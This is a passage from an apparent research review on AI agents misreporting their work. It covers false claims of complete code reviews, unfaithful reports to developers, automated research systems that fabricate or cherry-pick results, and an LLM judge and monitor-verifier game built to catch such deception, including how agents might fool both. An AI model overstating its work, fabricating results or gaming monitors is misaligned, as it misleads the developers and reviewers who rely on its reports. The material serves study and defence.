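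OpenAI had reported that training an earlier model, o3, on impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure reduced its false claims. The three GPT-5.6 models came out after that work, and 93.6% of their incomplete reviews were misleading. Honesty about impossible tasks may not carry over to tasks that are possible but tedious.

In a separate experiment with 1,200 runs, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited subagents. Delegation increased the share of reviews that touched every file for both the Claude and GPT models. Among the reviews that were still incomplete, however, the share that were misleading rose for the Claude models and stayed near 100% for the GPT models. A main agent may repeat a subagent's false claim, which Anthropic acknowledges Opus 5 can do. The comparison isn't exact, because delegation probably completed the easier reviews and left a harder group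 incomplete.

Each scenario also contains one to four planted defects. Before the runs, the researchers listed every line an agent would need to read to identify each defect. In a second judgment, an LLM determined whether the agent's report identified each defect.

| Type of review | Defects missed |
|---|---|
| Touched every file | 342 of 1,055 (32.4%) |
| Left the gap undisclosed | 273 of 650 (42.0%) |
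| Falsely claimed a complete review | 720 of 1,237 (58.2%) |
| Admitted the gap | 367 of 478 (76.8%) |

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that touched every file. Reading the right lines made the difference, with agents reporting 83.2% of defects when they had read all the relevant lines and 1.8% when they had not. The false claim itself did not cause the misses, since agents that admitted gaps missed even more, partly because admissions were common in the proof review, where the defects were hard to spot. But a user who receives an admission knows that someone still has to read the other files.

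### Reports from real coding sessions

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (November 2026) studied coding agents' reports to real developers, drawn from SWE-chat, a collection of conversations between developers and coding agents. They call a claim unfaithful if the agent's records contradict it or don't support it.

They first collected 395 claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. The records were good enough to classify 339 of them, some in more than one category.

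| Category | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 235 (69.3%) | The agent reported "Done" after passing 225 tests and uploading its changes, but it had uploaded them to the wrong place |
| Misreported observations | 45 (13.3%) | The agent reported "All clean" on the basis of a line that showed only that a code checker had run |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 (12.4%) | The agent presented one possible cause of silent audio as an established fact |
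| Misattributed evidence | 28 (8.3%) | The agent said a fix was part of a set of changes that had been merged an hour before the fix existed |

Many of these reports described real work. In the first example, the tests had passed and the upload had succeeded, so a quick search of the transcript would have supported the report, but the end state showed that the requested changes had not reached their destination. In another case, an agent reported that a new fix was running and healthy, but the health check had tested the previous version.

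The researchers could not settle the other 56 claims (14% of the total) from the records. Some records lacked code, images or information about what was running, and the researchers could not recreate the original environments. Checking the end state at the time might have resolved many of these claims. Leaving them out skews the categories towards well-documented errors. The collection is also skewed towards errors that users noticed and agents admitted, and agents often don't admit to cheating when asked.

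Yang and colleagues estimated how common unfaithful claims are from a separate random sample of 435 work reports. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.24%), and 100 of those had more than one. One researcher labelled the claims and another verified the labels. Claims that the records could not settle did not count as unfaithful, so the true share could be higher. The share could also differ in other projects, because SWE-chat covers only public projects whose developers chose to share their logs.

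User complaints show a similar problem, but they can't be used to calculate a rate per job. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of user-reported failures, found that 679 reports (10.3%) involved an agent misrepresenting its actions. One user found that an agent had not properly updated one of 15 files, although it had reported that it had.

### An LLM judge that checks each claim

Yang and colleagues used their categories to build FaithDetector, an LLM judge based on GPT-6 Astra. FaithDetector receives a report and the record of the preceding work, but not the later conversation. It picks out the checkable claims, compares each one with the record and returns a verdict with supporting evidence. For the baseline, they gave the same model the same records but only asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims.

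| Result on 2,356 claims | FaithDetector | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims caught | 87.0% | 59.7% |
| Flags that were correct | 90.9% | 78.8% |
| Faithful claims wrongly flagged | 2.2% | 4.2% |
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |

An F1 score combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ (the share of cases caught) as $2PR/(P+R)$. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for finding unfaithful claims and for recognising faithful ones. FaithDetector scored 88.91% on the first and 97.21% on the second, so its macro-F1 is higher than its score on unfaithful claims, which matter most. The published figures imply that about a fifth of the claims were unfaithful. If only 5% were, its precision would fall from 91% to about 67% at the same error rates.

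FaithDetector correctly flagged a report in which the agent claimed to have built a list with infinite scrolling, although the code loaded more items only when the user pressed a button. The baseline missed this. Another of FaithDetector's flags, on a report that an installation command had created a certain file, was counted as a false alarm. The annotators accepted the agent's claim because the file had been absent beforehand and the command normally creates it. FaithDetector flagged it because nothing in the record confirmed that the file existed afterwards. Under a stricter annotation rule, this flag would have counted as correct.

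Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their annotations may share errors with FaithDetector, which would make the detector look more accurate than it is. The miss rate also covers only claims that the researchers had extracted and labelled, so a false claim that both they and the detector overlooked would not count as a miss.

FaithDetector did much better than the judges Advani tested, although the two studies use different measures. It is based on a newer model and has to find evidence for every claim, while those judges gave a single verdict on a whole run. Its test was also easier, because its labels came from the same records it read. Advani's labels depended on the final state of a database, which a transcript may not fully show.

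### Research papers by automated systems

A scientific paper is also an outcome report, and its readers rarely see the full record of the work. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tested two automated research systems for four faults: choosing unsuitable benchmarks, letting test data leak into training, misusing performance measures, and selecting favourable results afterwards. The researchers found several of these faults, which were far easier to detect from logs and code than from the finished paper. They therefore recommend that journals and conferences require authors to submit their logs and code.

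At a research integrity conference in Vancouver, Shah later described more serious misconduct by the two systems, Agent Laboratory and AI Scientist v2. According to NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers*, which relays an article in Science, he said they had fabricated results when experiments did not go as expected, and had repeated an experiment and reported only the best outcome. Samuel Schmidgall, who helped develop Agent Laboratory, took the findings seriously but pointed out that such systems already warn users that people must oversee every stage.

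Fabrication and selective reporting need different checks. Searching the log for a matching run can expose an invented number, but not one selected from several real runs. If an experiment's results average 80% with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the best of five runs will average about 82.3%. A reviewer who only confirms that the reported run took place will accept the higher figure, so she also has to look for runs that the paper left out.

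Agents often invent data after a technical failure. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026) cites log analyses of agents that generated placeholder data after their experiments failed, then reported results as if the analysis had worked. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) cites MLR-Bench, a benchmark in which about 80% of the inspected cases had fabricated or invalidated results. That figure covers more than fabrication, since an honest mistake can also invalidate a result.

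### Checking an accusation before penalising the agent

Developers could penalise false reports during training, but then a monitor's false accusations would punish honest work. In November 2026, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, proposed verifying each accusation first. A monitor reads the whole transcript and either describes a deception or reports that it found none. A separate verifier then checks the monitor's statement against the transcript and gives it a score $V$:

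$$V = \begin{cases} +c & \text{if the monitor correctly exposes a deception}\\ 0 & \text{if it correctly finds none}\\ -c & \text{if it makes a false accusation or misses a deception}\end{cases}$$

The monitor's reward is $V$, which rises when it makes accusations it can support and falls when it makes others. The agent's reward is $R_{\text{obs}}-\lambda V$, where $R_{\text{obs}}$ is the reward for the outcome the evaluator sees and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. A monitor that misses a deception therefore also gives the agent a bonus of $\lambda c$, so the method trains the monitor faster than the agent to keep the monitor accurate.

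Li and colleagues prove that with a perfect verifier and a large enough penalty, the monitor is accurate and the agent does not deceive at every equilibrium of the game. This result can still hold if the verifier makes some errors. Let $\varepsilon$ be its largest average error in scoring any statement about any transcript. For an honest run, a correct finding of no deception scores at least $-\varepsilon$ and a false accusation scores at most $-c+\varepsilon$, so the correct finding is sure to score higher if $\varepsilon < c/2$. The penalty must still exceed what the agent gains by deceiving.

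This condition is hard to meet because $\varepsilon$ is a worst case. If the verifier reliably accepts even one kind of false accusation, the guarantee fails, however accurate the verifier is otherwise. Because the verifier looks for evidence in the transcript, it would probably clear the 11 overconfident reports in Incident-Arena. Clearing them is reasonable if the aim is to punish deception, but the owner would still have a broken service and a report that it works.

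Li and colleagues use a language model as the verifier, supported by fixed checks. They tested the method on models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. It reduced deception in role-play by 26.0% more than the strongest competing method, and it increased success without deception by 15.3% on search questions and 39.8% on simulated shopping. The gains persisted when a weaker model monitored a stronger agent.

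A larger agent might still find reports that both the monitor and the verifier accept, as the Qwen simulator did with its judge. Yang and colleagues see the same risk in using a detector like theirs in training.
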